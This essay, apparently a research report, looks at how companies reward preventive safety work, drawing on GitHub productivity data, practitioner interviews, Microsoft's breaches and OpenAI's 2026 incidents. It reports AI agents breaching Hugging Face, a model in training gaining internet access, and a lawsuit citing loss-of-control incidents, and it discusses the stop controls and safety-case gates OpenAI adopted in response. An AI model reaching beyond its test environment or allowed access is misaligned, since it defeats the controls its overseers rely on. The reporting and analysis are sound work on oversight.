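In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who began using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The study covers tools that complete code automatically, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work on their own.

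Together, the tools raised the number of lines of code to about 17 times its earlier level. Commits, bundles of changes that a programmer saves together, rose by 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. If a company rated engineers on commits, their productivity would appear to have nearly tripled.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and managing releases, and estimate that more code is a poor substitute for this work. A manager under pressure to ship might try to eliminate the delay this work causes, but some of the work is preventive. At the company that doubled its output, reviewers kept up partly by approving more changes without comment.

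This study offers even less evidence about quality, which Demirer and colleagues could judge only indirectly, from ratings and downloads in four software marketplaces. More new apps appeared there, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. Many of the apps may have been poor, or customers may not have found them yet. Ratings can show that an app is annoying, but they are unlikely to reveal a well-hidden security flaw. The study also leaves out software that companies build only for their own use, which would include an AI developer's test environments.

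### Rating engineers on their use of AI

Some companies have gone further and measured how much their engineers use AI, regardless of what they produce with it. *Tech firms aren't just encouraging workers to use AI. They're enforcing It*, a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes several schemes. Google let managers consider AI use in some software engineers' reviews. Meta planned to include it in a new review system that can track how many lines of code an engineer wrote with AI. Microsoft's managers asked about it in performance discussions. At Amazon's cloud division, it didn't count in reviews, but managers considered it when deciding on promotions.

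Amazon's experience shows how quickly people can game such a measure if they think it counts, even when the official rules say otherwise. The company wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and staff could compare their use on internal leaderboards that counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* relays a Financial Times report that some employees had AI agents do unnecessary tasks to raise their totals. Amazon said the totals didn't affect reviews, but one employee said managers were looking at them.

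After outages at Amazon, an internal note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in incidents with a high blast radius. In March 2026 the company decided to require senior engineers to approve such changes, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). This was a reasonable safeguard, but it gave senior engineers more to review while other engineers had a reason to produce more AI-written code.

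Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* reports that Amazon closed KiroRank, a leaderboard that employees had built, in May because it was encouraging people to inflate their AI use. Meta had closed a similar leaderboard in April because its data had leaked outside the company. People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees* reports that the top user on Meta's leaderboard had used 281 billion tokens in 30 days.

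Amazon published new guidance for its engineers in October. In it, the company calls token use and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures and says that long-term outcomes are better, according to Mint's *Amazon warns engineers against ‘tokenmaxxing’*. Amazon also says that engineers who find that AI doesn't help with their work should say so, and that it won't treat this as a failing.

Judging people on long-term outcomes should help those who do preventive work, if managers follow the guidance. But Marc Brooker, a senior engineer at Amazon's cloud division, told CNBC that the division looks at "feature velocity", according to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*. This includes product launches and successful changes to the systems customers use. An engineer who hardened a test environment might get no credit under that measure, because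 customers never use test environments.

### What is left for a review to measure

By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied, based on the company's own labels. The name on a change may no longer indicate much about who did the thinking. Managers outside engineering have the same problem. In a survey commissioned by the software company monday.com, 63% of business leaders in Singapore said it had become harder to judge an employee's original contribution, according to The Business Times' *Performance appraisals*. Among leaders who had changed their evaluations, 75% rewarded how often employees used AI, and 63% gave more weight to critical thinking.

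AI reduces the number of features an engineer gives up to do preventive work only if it speeds up that work more than it speeds up features. Suppose it cuts both the calendar feature and the hardening project from a quarter to a month. The engineer could now do both in one quarter, but she could also build three features. The hardening project would still take the place of one feature, as it did before, so faster coding doesn't necessarily make prevention more attractive to her.

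Engineers' judgement may become the most useful thing to assess, because they still have to decide what the AI should build, notice when its work is wrong, and refuse to release something unsafe. In the talk covered by 大谷, Vogels used "verification debt" for the gap that opens when AI writes code faster than people can understand it, and he recommended that people review each other's code even more than before.

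A company could test that skill by planting harmless faults in some of the changes that engineers review. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of them and a careless one catches 50%, and each receives two a month, or 12 over six months. If passing requires catching at least eight, about 93% of careful reviewers would pass, compared with 19% of careless ones. This test is too rough to decide someone's pay by itself, but a manager would learn far more from it in one review period than from six months without a breach.

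The planted-fault test would work less well once people learned what kinds of faults to expect. It would also cover only submitted code, so an engineer could catch every planted fault and never ask whether the test environment needed an alarm.

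## Interviews and surveys of AI practitioners

Company records can show how much code engineers wrote, but researchers have to ask engineers which work they thought their managers would reward. Since 2019, researchers have interviewed and surveyed thousands of people who work on AI products, mostly about "responsible AI", which covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 of these studies. The reviewers searched academic databases for peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025, followed citations until they found nothing new, and grouped the findings by theme. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants each. Only two papers reported controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia.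 All nine reviewers had published studies of this kind, and five of them work at Microsoft.

### Work that companies put second

More than 120 of the papers, about three-quarters, report that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. This doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies do so, because a paper could count even if only a few of its participants mentioned the problem.

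Companies tend to assign software engineers to building models first, which leaves few people to test those models for bias. Testers often have to fit their work into product teams' schedules, and participants in two recent studies said they had time only for superficial checks. Some burn out from doing work outside their jobs. Others avoid responsible AI and choose projects with more resources. Startups have the most trouble, because they are struggling to survive and lack the dedicated teams that large companies have. An engineer who sees colleagues abandon such work may conclude that hardening a test environment would be bad for her career, regardless of the company's rating policy.

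According to Deng and colleagues, Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. In the second interviews, the practitioners thought people in the field took AI ethics more seriously than before. Studies since 2023 also describe more specialist jobs and more established testing procedures. But papers from 2024 and 2025 still report shortages of staff and time, so awareness seems to have grown faster than support.

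The review's best evidence about rewards concerns documentation, such as records of how a team tested a model. Studies from 2018 to 2022 found that teams often kept no such records, partly because they had little incentive to. In two later studies, companies had made good documentation a performance target for some practitioners, which motivated them to keep it up even though it was laborious. That suggests people do more preventive work when it counts in their reviews, although new regulations were also encouraging documentation in the same years. Engineers can also complete a form about a test environment without closing any of its network routes, and practitioners in other studies worried that documentation was becoming a box-ticking exercise.

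### Arguments that win support

Practitioners described four ways to persuade managers to support responsible AI. They can reduce the effort it takes, for example with tools that fit engineers' existing routines. They can also argue that it protects the company's profits and reputation in the long run, show that customers want it, or point to laws that require it or soon will.

Customer demand and regulation have an advantage over long-run profit as reasons for preventive safety work, because they can make it pay off sooner. A customer may refuse to sign a contract this quarter, and a law takes effect on a known date. Several studies also warn that a company motivated only by its reputation may settle for looking responsible. Customer demand would give a company less reason to harden a test environment that customers never use, unless they ask for evidence of the company's security.

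None of the four arguments is about changing how a company rates or pays the people who do the work. They may help a manager get approval for a hardening project, but the engineer who carries it out could still get a poor rating.

### What reviews counted

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Their interview guide included questions about what a company wanted its pay and review system to encourage and what the system encouraged in practice.

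Interviewees most commonly said that their companies judged them on work that brought in revenue. Product teams had short deadlines and favoured goals that were easy to measure. Eleven of the 26 did their responsible AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. One interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. Rakova and colleagues count performance reviews that ignore responsible AI among the main difficulties, but they don't say how many interviewees raised this problem.

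In several cases, volunteers still investigated possible bias in models close to release, and only their results persuaded the company to set up a full-time team. This supports the economists' assumption that people will do some useful work without a reward, but relying on volunteers is fragile because they can stop at any time. A few interviewees already had responsible AI as an explicit, paid part of their jobs.

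In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found similar problems in 25 interviews, mostly with people whose job was to promote ethics inside technology companies. Companies prioritized launch dates and often did not act on requests that might delay a launch. Ali and colleagues concluded that companies were likely to judge people on how much they improved the company's main metrics, so someone who checked an ethical concern could miss out on a promotion.

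One interviewee, an intern, had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose his company more money than slowing it down. He never saw anyone find such proof. An engineer would face the same difficulty if her manager asked how much money a hardened test environment had saved.

When ethics staff offered engineers a tool for measuring fairness, some asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. They seem to have been willing to work towards a target, but often nobody could say what it should be. Another interviewee was advised that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the company's "North Star" metrics, a phrase OpenAI's president used for revenue in 2026.

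Frequent reorganisations made it harder for ethics staff to find out what earlier teams had learned and to keep up the relationships their work depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Speaking up also carried personal risk. One man left his company because he expected to be the one who had to call for a launch to stop, with no protection if he did.

Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that one small team couldn't check every product, which may be true. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias, but he said that it was well managed and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there. A manager who believes that problems are rare has little reason to reward someone for preventing them.

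### Data problems that surfaced years later

The interviews that come closest to covering preventive work whose benefits come later are about data work. In 2020, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and parts of Africa who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection and road safety (*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, 2021). Checking and documenting the data for such a system makes it less likely to fail later. The interviewees said this work was hard to track and earned little recognition, while building new models led to publications and jobs.

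Of the 53 practitioners interviewed, 49 had experienced at least one "data cascade", an early data problem that causes growing damage later. Some cascades took two or three years to appear. In one road-safety project, a traffic camera that moved slightly in bad weather could stop the system from detecting violations. Careful records could prevent a lot of damage. One team collecting data in a Nordic ocean took such detailed notes that an entry about a lunch break later helped them save a large part of their dataset.

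Sambasivan and colleagues linked cascades to conflicting rewards for 32% of participants. Changes in the physical world (55%) and a lack of expertise in the subject (43%) were more common triggers. Almost all participants had experienced a cascade, so the study can't show whether cascades were less common on teams that rewarded data work than on teams that didn't.

The conflicts over rewards were often between developers and the nurses, farmers or wildlife patrollers who collected their data. A health worker in India lost the motivation to collect good data because the pay was the same regardless of quality. But some field workers who were paid for each task made data up, as did some who earned nothing extra. High payments also sometimes led people to collect too much of one kind of data. This is another example of the multitasking problem, in work where mistakes may stay hidden for years.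 Sambasivan and colleagues recommended that companies count data maintenance and repairs in promotions, but they didn't test whether this would prevent cascades.

### Product managers and promotions

These three sets of interviews took place before most companies were building products with generative AI. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked about the technology in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewing 25 product managers in the United States, who set a team's priorities and prepare its products for launch. They heard a complaint similar to those in the earlier interviews. One manager wanted a promotion but couldn't get it without shipping something, and said that rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff".

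The ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed had described product managers as the people who resisted delays. Product managers themselves said they were under pressure from the same rewards, and they tended to assume that other teams or more senior managers were responsible for ethics.

Smith and colleagues then surveyed 303 people in product jobs, who could tick any number of obstacles to using generative AI responsibly. Only 37% ticked a lack of incentives. More people chose unclear expectations about what "responsibility" looks like (77%), a lack of resources or tools (46%) and a lack of training (39%). The 77% and the 27% who said they faced no obstacles add up to more than 100%, so either some people ticked both boxes or one of the figures is wrong. Still, the survey suggests that rewards are only part of the problem, since a bonus alone won't teach an engineer how to secure a test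 environment.

The survey also asked about eight responsible practices. People who reported clear incentives at work were more likely to report six of them, including audits and adversarial testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). For the other two, protecting private data and making models more transparent, the link was too weak to rule out chance. Smith and colleagues conclude that people can do cheap, individual tasks without incentives, but that work that needs a team and a budget depends on incentives. If so, an engineer without incentives might still replace a shared password but be unable to organise a month of adversarial testing.

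That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers measured each link with an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. A ratio of 1 means no link. For clear incentives, the ratio was 1.55 for both of the less demanding practices and 1.87 for one of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The paper's largest effect was for having a company policy on generative AI, which had an odds ratio of 14.44 for adversarial testing. The paper describes this as making the practice fourteen times more likely, but the figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, the odds ratio would imply that about 43% of people with one did, which is nearly nine times as many.

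None of these links shows that incentives caused the practices. A company that rewards audits probably also employs people who know how to do them, and someone who runs audits is more likely to know about the reward. About a fifth of the respondents worked in IT, and many respondents may have used AI tools without building any. Google funded the study.

### Who agrees to an interview

Many of the people in these studies already believed their work deserved more support. Rakova and colleagues interviewed only people whose work involved responsible AI, and found some of them through other interviewees. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the study may have missed some of the best and worst experiences.

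Interviewing only engineers who promote responsible AI could greatly exaggerate how many engineers think that reviews ignore preventive work. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, of whom 100 promote responsible AI, and that 70% of those 100 and 20% of the other 900 hold this view. That is 25% of all the engineers, but researchers who interview only the 100 will hear the complaint from about 70%. Repeating the study in the same way won't correct the error, so the 120 papers are much weaker evidence than 120 independent tests would be.

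The studies' agreement is still some evidence, because they cover many companies, jobs and years, so one bad manager or unusual employer can't explain it. Product managers who want to ship describe the same rewards as ethics staff who ask them to wait. The accounts also fit companies' own statements, such as OpenAI's memo about revenue.

Beliefs about rewards can affect engineers' work even when those beliefs are wrong. An engineer who expects no credit for hardening a system, for example, may build a calendar feature instead. Interviews are good evidence of what people believe, but measuring how much more preventive work they would do under a different review system takes an experiment.

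Many of these studies are about fairness work, which also differs from preventing rare disasters. An engineer can measure how well a model works for different groups of people, improve it, and show her manager the improvement. She can't show that she prevented a breach that might happen once in fifty years, so the rewards for preventing one may be even weaker than those for fairness work. But an unfair model mostly harms people outside the company, while the theft of a model's weights would hurt the company itself, so managers may be more willing to reward security than fairness. These studies don't show which difference matters more.

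### Staff at frontier developers

Deng and colleagues say that researchers should study frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where speed and stakes may create different pressures. No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a representative sample of these companies' staff how safety work affects their reviews and pay.

The closest survey is an anonymous one by Coventry University and AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns. It is open to staff at those four companies, as well as Meta and Microsoft's AI division. Its questions cover what stops people from speaking up and how their companies handle concerns. To screen out outsiders, it also includes questions that only people in the industry should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to be public yet. The results will be useful,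 though respondents will be self-selected and the announced topics don't include ratings or pay.

Some AI companies may not welcome outside groups questioning their employees. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

Surveying the companies themselves is easier but less informative. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a safety index whose makers sent a survey to nine companies. Five completed it, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond. A company has reason to describe its safety practices favourably, and its official answer may not match what an engineer hears in her performance review.

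The evidence that staff are worried about AI itself is clearer. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 as concern about the technology grew. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described similar worries in a government-commissioned report. These worries provide little evidence about how developers reward safety work, because someone can fear a catastrophe and still get good ratings for working to prevent one.

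A developer could investigate this more easily than outsiders can. It could describe the calendar feature and the hardened test environment to randomly chosen engineers and to the managers who set the ratings, and ask both groups which would earn the better rating. If 80% of the engineers but only 40% of the managers picked the feature, part of the problem would be engineers' mistaken belief about reviews, and managers could start by explaining how they judge such work. If 80% of both groups picked it, the company would have to change the reviews. Managers might give the answer that sounds best, so the company should also check what ratings it gave engineers who had done similar work.

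## Case reports from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

Many of the practitioners in those interviews wanted their companies to count preventive work in performance reviews. In 2024, after two serious breaches, Microsoft began counting one kind of preventive work, protecting its systems from hackers, in every employee's review.

### The key that Microsoft stopped replacing

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into the email accounts of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code Microsoft's systems used to confirm that somebody had logged in. The key let them pose as almost any user.

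The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major breaches for the US government, describes how an old key could do so much damage in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board found that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff used to replace such keys by hand, but the company stopped all manual replacement after a large cloud outage in 2021. It hadn't finished building an automatic system, and no alarm warned staff that a key was too old.

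The decision may have looked sensible at the time, because an outage upsets customers immediately, while an old key does no harm until somebody steals it. In this case the harm came to light about two years later, after at least one more round of annual reviews.

It would also have been hard for Microsoft to hold anyone responsible for the theft, or to decide whose pay to claw back. The company investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key, and it still didn't know the answer when the Board published its report.

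The Board concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Its best evidence is that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, which makes it harder to argue that such skilled hackers would have succeeded anywhere. The Board advised Microsoft's leaders to consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially, so that the two wouldn't compete for resources.

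The Board lists seven reasons for its verdict, and none concerns how Microsoft rated or paid its engineers. Some former employees have described those practices.

### A warning that product managers turned down

In 2024 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, published the account of Andrew Harris, who worked on security at Microsoft from 2014 to 2020. Harris had found a flaw in a widely used program for logging in to cloud services. Hackers who had already broken into a customer's own servers could use the flaw to forge logins to the customer's cloud accounts, leaving very little trace.

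Harris knew that a permanent repair would take time, so as a stopgap he proposed telling customers to switch off a feature that let their staff log in once for everything. He recalls a product manager objecting that a public warning would tip off attackers. He says the manager also worried that the change would inconvenience the federal government, which was about to award a huge cloud contract, and that Microsoft would lose an advantage over its competitor Okta. Harris says the manager called the refusal a business decision, not a technical one.

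Harris left in August 2020. Within months, US officials confirmed the attack known as SolarWinds, in which Russian hackers used the flaw to take data from several federal agencies. Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It said its assessment of the flaw had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. Harris's account calls for some caution because he now works for a competitor, but former colleagues supported it.

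Former members of the Microsoft team that handled reports of security flaws told ProPublica that product managers had little reason to fix flaws quickly, because their pay depended on releasing new products and features that brought in revenue. Nate Warfield, who spent four years on the team, said people in the cloud division won promotions for releasing "the next new shiny thing" and not for fixing security bugs. The team was short of staff and received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month. Another former member said this trained people to look for reasons not to fix things.

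These recollections fit the multitasking problem well, but individual pay may not explain what happened to Harris's warning. The objections he recalls were mostly about a government contract and a competitor. If the company's leaders wanted the contract more than the fix, a product manager on a flat salary might have given him the same answer, and changing engineers' reviews would not have helped.

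In 2002 Microsoft's founder, Bill Gates, told all staff to choose security when it conflicted with adding features. According to ProPublica, product teams responded at first, but the security team lost its influence over time.

### Security in everyone's review

After the Board's report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave staff much the same instruction as Gates had. In *Security above all else* (2024), the company also announced that it was expanding its Secure Future Initiative, a security programme begun in November 2023. This time it changed performance reviews as well.

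Every Microsoft employee now has a "Security Core Priority". According to TechBriefly (2024), it combines a basic expectation that people will think about security in their daily work with goals that each employee chooses to suit their job. Employees first set these goals in the financial year that began in July 2024.

Microsoft employees record their security work in Connect, the online tool the company uses for the rest of the performance review. The Verge Today's *Microsoft security performance reviews employees top priority* quotes guidance in which Microsoft asks staff to record their "impact" on security each time they complete a Connect. Technical staff can show that they considered security from the start of a design, followed established practices, and made products secure by default. Executives also have a security priority.

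This would help the engineer with the test environment. Her review would already include a security goal, so she wouldn't have to argue that closing network routes belongs in it. Other managers' engineers would have security goals too, so hers wouldn't seem unusual in a calibration meeting.

An engineer with a security goal would still have to describe the impact of a breach that didn't happen, and she could choose an easy goal. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published how much the goal counts towards a rating, so outsiders can't estimate how strong an incentive it is. By July 2026 more than 99% of full-time staff had completed a compulsory course on conduct and trust, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). Because nearly everyone completes it, the course can't help a manager tell a careful engineer from a careless one. If most security goals were met as widely, they would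 have almost no effect on pay.

Security also has to compete with the other things that Microsoft's managers now ask about, including how much their engineers use AI.

### How much of the chief executive's pay depends on security

Executives' pay is easier to examine because American companies have to publish it. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), a document for shareholders, gives the formula for Nadella's pay in the year to June 2025. His salary was $2.5 million, his target cash bonus $7.5 million, and his target share award $50 million. The table breaks down these amounts by what they depended on.

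| What the pay depended on | Value if Nadella exactly met the target |
|---|---|
| Revenue growth in the Azure cloud business | $17.5 million |
| Revenue growth in Microsoft's other cloud services | $17.5 million |
| Revenue growth in consumer services | $7.5 million |
| Revenue growth in Xbox games and services | $7.5 million |
| Company revenue and operating income | $5.25 million |
| Security | $0.75 million |
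| Products, customers and other stakeholders | $0.75 million |
| Culture | $0.75 million |
| Nothing (salary) | $2.5 million |

Security therefore accounted for 1.25% of his target pay, and Xbox revenue counted ten times as much. Microsoft's board could score him from 0% to 200% on security and gave him 140%, which was worth $1.05 million. The difference between the lowest and highest possible scores was $1.5 million, while his total pay that year was $96.4 million.

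The board had earlier reduced Nadella's cash bonus at his request because of the cyberattacks. Fortune (2024) reported that his total pay still rose by more than 60%, to over $79 million. In the following financial years it rose to $96.4 million and then fell to $90.6 million. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, a fall in Xbox revenue helped reduce Nadella's most recent bonus.

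Nadella has a financial reason to care about security besides his security bonus. A disastrous breach could drive away cloud customers, which would hurt most of the other items in the table. He may also care more about his reputation than about another million dollars. But the security bonus adds very little to these motives, and Microsoft could easily have made it larger.

The board's reasons for the 140% score are mostly about effort. They include dedicating the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the initiative and starting a security programme with European governments. The board also cites "quantifiable progress" in areas such as protecting identities. These are leading indicators of a sort, but the number of engineers on a project doesn't measure how much safer it made anyone.

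### What Microsoft's progress reports show

Microsoft divided the initiative into 28 objectives and has reported on them several times. The first row of the table comes from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the second from its next progress page, and the third from its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

| Report | Objectives at their target | Nearing completion | Significant progress |
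|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | None reported | 5 | 11 |
| November 2025 | None reported | 5 | 12 |
| July 2026 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The number of objectives with at least "significant progress" rose from 16 to 18 in fifteen months. That is slow, though the remaining objectives may be the hardest. Microsoft also decides for itself what counts as significant.

Some of the individual measures are more informative. In April 2025, 92% of employees' main work accounts used a login method that resists phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up their passwords. By July 2026 the figure was 99.97%, although Microsoft had switched from counting accounts to counting pairs of users and devices. It had also shut down 1.4 million unused apps and removed public access from more than 732,000 resources. This is the same sort of work as closing unneeded network routes in a test environment, and an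 inspector could check it without waiting for a breach.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (November 2025) reports that engineers' "sentiment" about security had improved by nine points since early 2024, but it doesn't explain what Microsoft asked them. Engineers whose reviews now include security also have a reason to answer positively.

These figures can't isolate the effect of the new reviews, because Microsoft changed so much else at the same time. It assigned the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to the work for 11 months, and engineers assigned to close network routes will do so whatever their reviews reward. TechRepublic also lists company-wide training, a new council of security executives, and weekly progress checks by senior leaders. Microsoft was also trying to win back the trust of the American government, one of its biggest customers. Every employee got the new priority at about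 the same time, so there is no comparison group. Microsoft could have learned much more by starting with half of its divisions and adding the others a year later.

Later breaches don't show whether the reviews work either. In July 2025, a year after Microsoft added security to its performance reviews, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, its software for sharing documents, on servers that customers ran themselves. But engineers may have written the faulty code long before the reviews changed, and nobody knows how many other breaches the initiative prevented. If the new reviews work, they will mostly affect new software, and hackers will go on attacking the old software for years.

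### Google's promotion committees

Former Microsoft employees said the company rewarded launches. A well-known account from Google suggests that a promotion system can fail to reward maintenance work without anyone intending it.

Michael Lynch, a software engineer, explained in an essay on his website why he left Google in 2018. At that time, promotions were decided by a committee of senior engineers and managers who had never worked with the applicant. To prevent favouritism, they relied on a file of the applicant's documents and colleagues' recommendations. Lynch had spent much of his time repairing an old data-processing system that kept failing. He fixed dozens of bugs and wrote automated tests to stop them from coming back. The committee turned him down for promotion, partly because it couldn't see the impact of his work.

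Lynch's few metrics made his work look harmful. The number of known bugs rose because he was finding them, and recorded failures rose because he had changed the system to stop when something was wrong instead of quietly passing on bad data. Nobody measured the hours his repairs saved other engineers. He concluded that he should choose projects a committee would notice, and later decided he would rather leave.

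The same thing could happen to an engineer who adds an alarm to a test environment. Suppose models try to use a forbidden network route 50 times a month and the old alarm catches 20% of the attempts, so the log records 10. The engineer improves both the environment and the alarm. Attempts fall to 20 a month, but the new alarm catches 90% of them, so the log records 18. Logged attempts have nearly doubled even though the environment is safer. Her manager would understand this, but a committee of strangers reading a summary might not.

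Lynch's essay is one disappointed applicant's account, and the committee may have had other good reasons to turn him down. Engineers who won promotion for maintenance had much less reason to write about it. Google has since replaced its review system, but it still rates employees on their "impact", the criterion Lynch had trouble with. Managers of some software engineers may now also consider how those engineers use AI.

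### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The incident may show something about how OpenAI sets priorities.

In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Bonta also blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and ITPro does not report how OpenAI rated or paid the engineers involved. The case could eventually bring out internal messages and records that show this.

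If the figure of 80 is about right, OpenAI has enough incidents to learn from, which people who do preventive work usually lack. It could count how often somebody had proposed a safeguard beforehand and a manager had postponed it to meet a deadline. Release pressure would be a serious part of the problem if that happened in 40 of the 80, but if it happened in only two, OpenAI would do better to look for technical weaknesses that nobody had thought of.

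OpenAI set out its response on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI acknowledged that isolated test environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and said that it had rebuilt its internal research systems after the July incident. Staff can now order a research job to stop, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds. OpenAI also requires evidence about a model's behaviour throughout training. It accepts that these measures slow its releases.

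Despite the rebuilding, a model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

### What a pause costs, and who pays

When a safety failure leads to a pause, engineers lose working time almost immediately, much as they do under an error budget. In theory, this gives them a reason to prevent the next failure, but the reason is weak for any one engineer. If hardening cuts the yearly chance of a breach by two percentage points, as in the earlier example, and a breach would stop everyone's work for 11 days, the hardening saves each engineer an average of 0.22 days a year, or about five hours. If the pause would stop 500 people, the total saving is 110 person-days a year, more than enough to justify a few weeks of one engineer's time. But she would get back only her own five hours, so her manager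 would still have to reward her for the time she saves everyone else.

The same thing can happen between companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers held themselves to similar standards. OpenAI wants common safety standards so that developers who take more precautions don't lose out. Its argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that would like its competitors to slow down. At least one competitor, Anthropic, has accepted a longer delay than OpenAI's. It postponed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

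### Whether a release gate makes prevention count

OpenAI's reviews could do more for preventive work than pauses do, because they come before anything goes wrong. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make its own as rigorous.

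A gate of this kind could solve the delay problem for the engineer with the free quarter. If her team can't continue a training run until they show that the test environment is secure, hardening it has a visible benefit as soon as the run goes ahead. She could also write in her self-assessment that the run passed its review at the first attempt, which other managers can understand. And since the company trains new models all the time, the next review would come before anyone had forgotten the environment.

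All this depends on whether reviewers examine the environment or only the paperwork. Suppose an environment needs two weeks of hardening. If the team skips that work and reviewers attack the environment, it fails and the run slips by six weeks. If reviewers only read the team's documents, it passes. A team that cares only about speed will therefore do the hardening only if reviewers attack more than a third of environments, because skipping it saves two weeks but risks losing six. If senior managers overrule half of the failures, reviewers would have to attack more than two-thirds.

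Teams in other industries have treated gates as paperwork. The carmaker's engineers reported design phases as complete when they weren't, and some of Google's developers described launches as minor updates to avoid a review. Safety cases can also become paperwork. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had produced many documents with little thought, and had missed the danger because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

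Paperwork can still help, since an engineer who has to write down how a model might escape its environment may notice a network route she had forgotten. It is most dangerous when the company rewards her for finishing the document on time and nobody checks whether it is accurate.

It also matters who can approve a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, sets up a group of senior staff who recommend safeguards before a release. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. These leaders understand the whole business, but they are also under the most pressure to bring in revenue.

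In September the company described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". About two months later its president told staff that revenue was the north star. These statements suggest a conflict between safety and revenue. The two don't always conflict, since customers avoid unsafe products, but when they do, an engineer will want to know which one her manager will use in her review.

### Outside assessors

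Outsiders could help show whether the new reviews have any practical effect. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro reports that they may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

The assessors' access to employees is more limited. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.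 An engineer who wanted to tell them that her manager had cancelled a safeguard to save time would probably hesitate.

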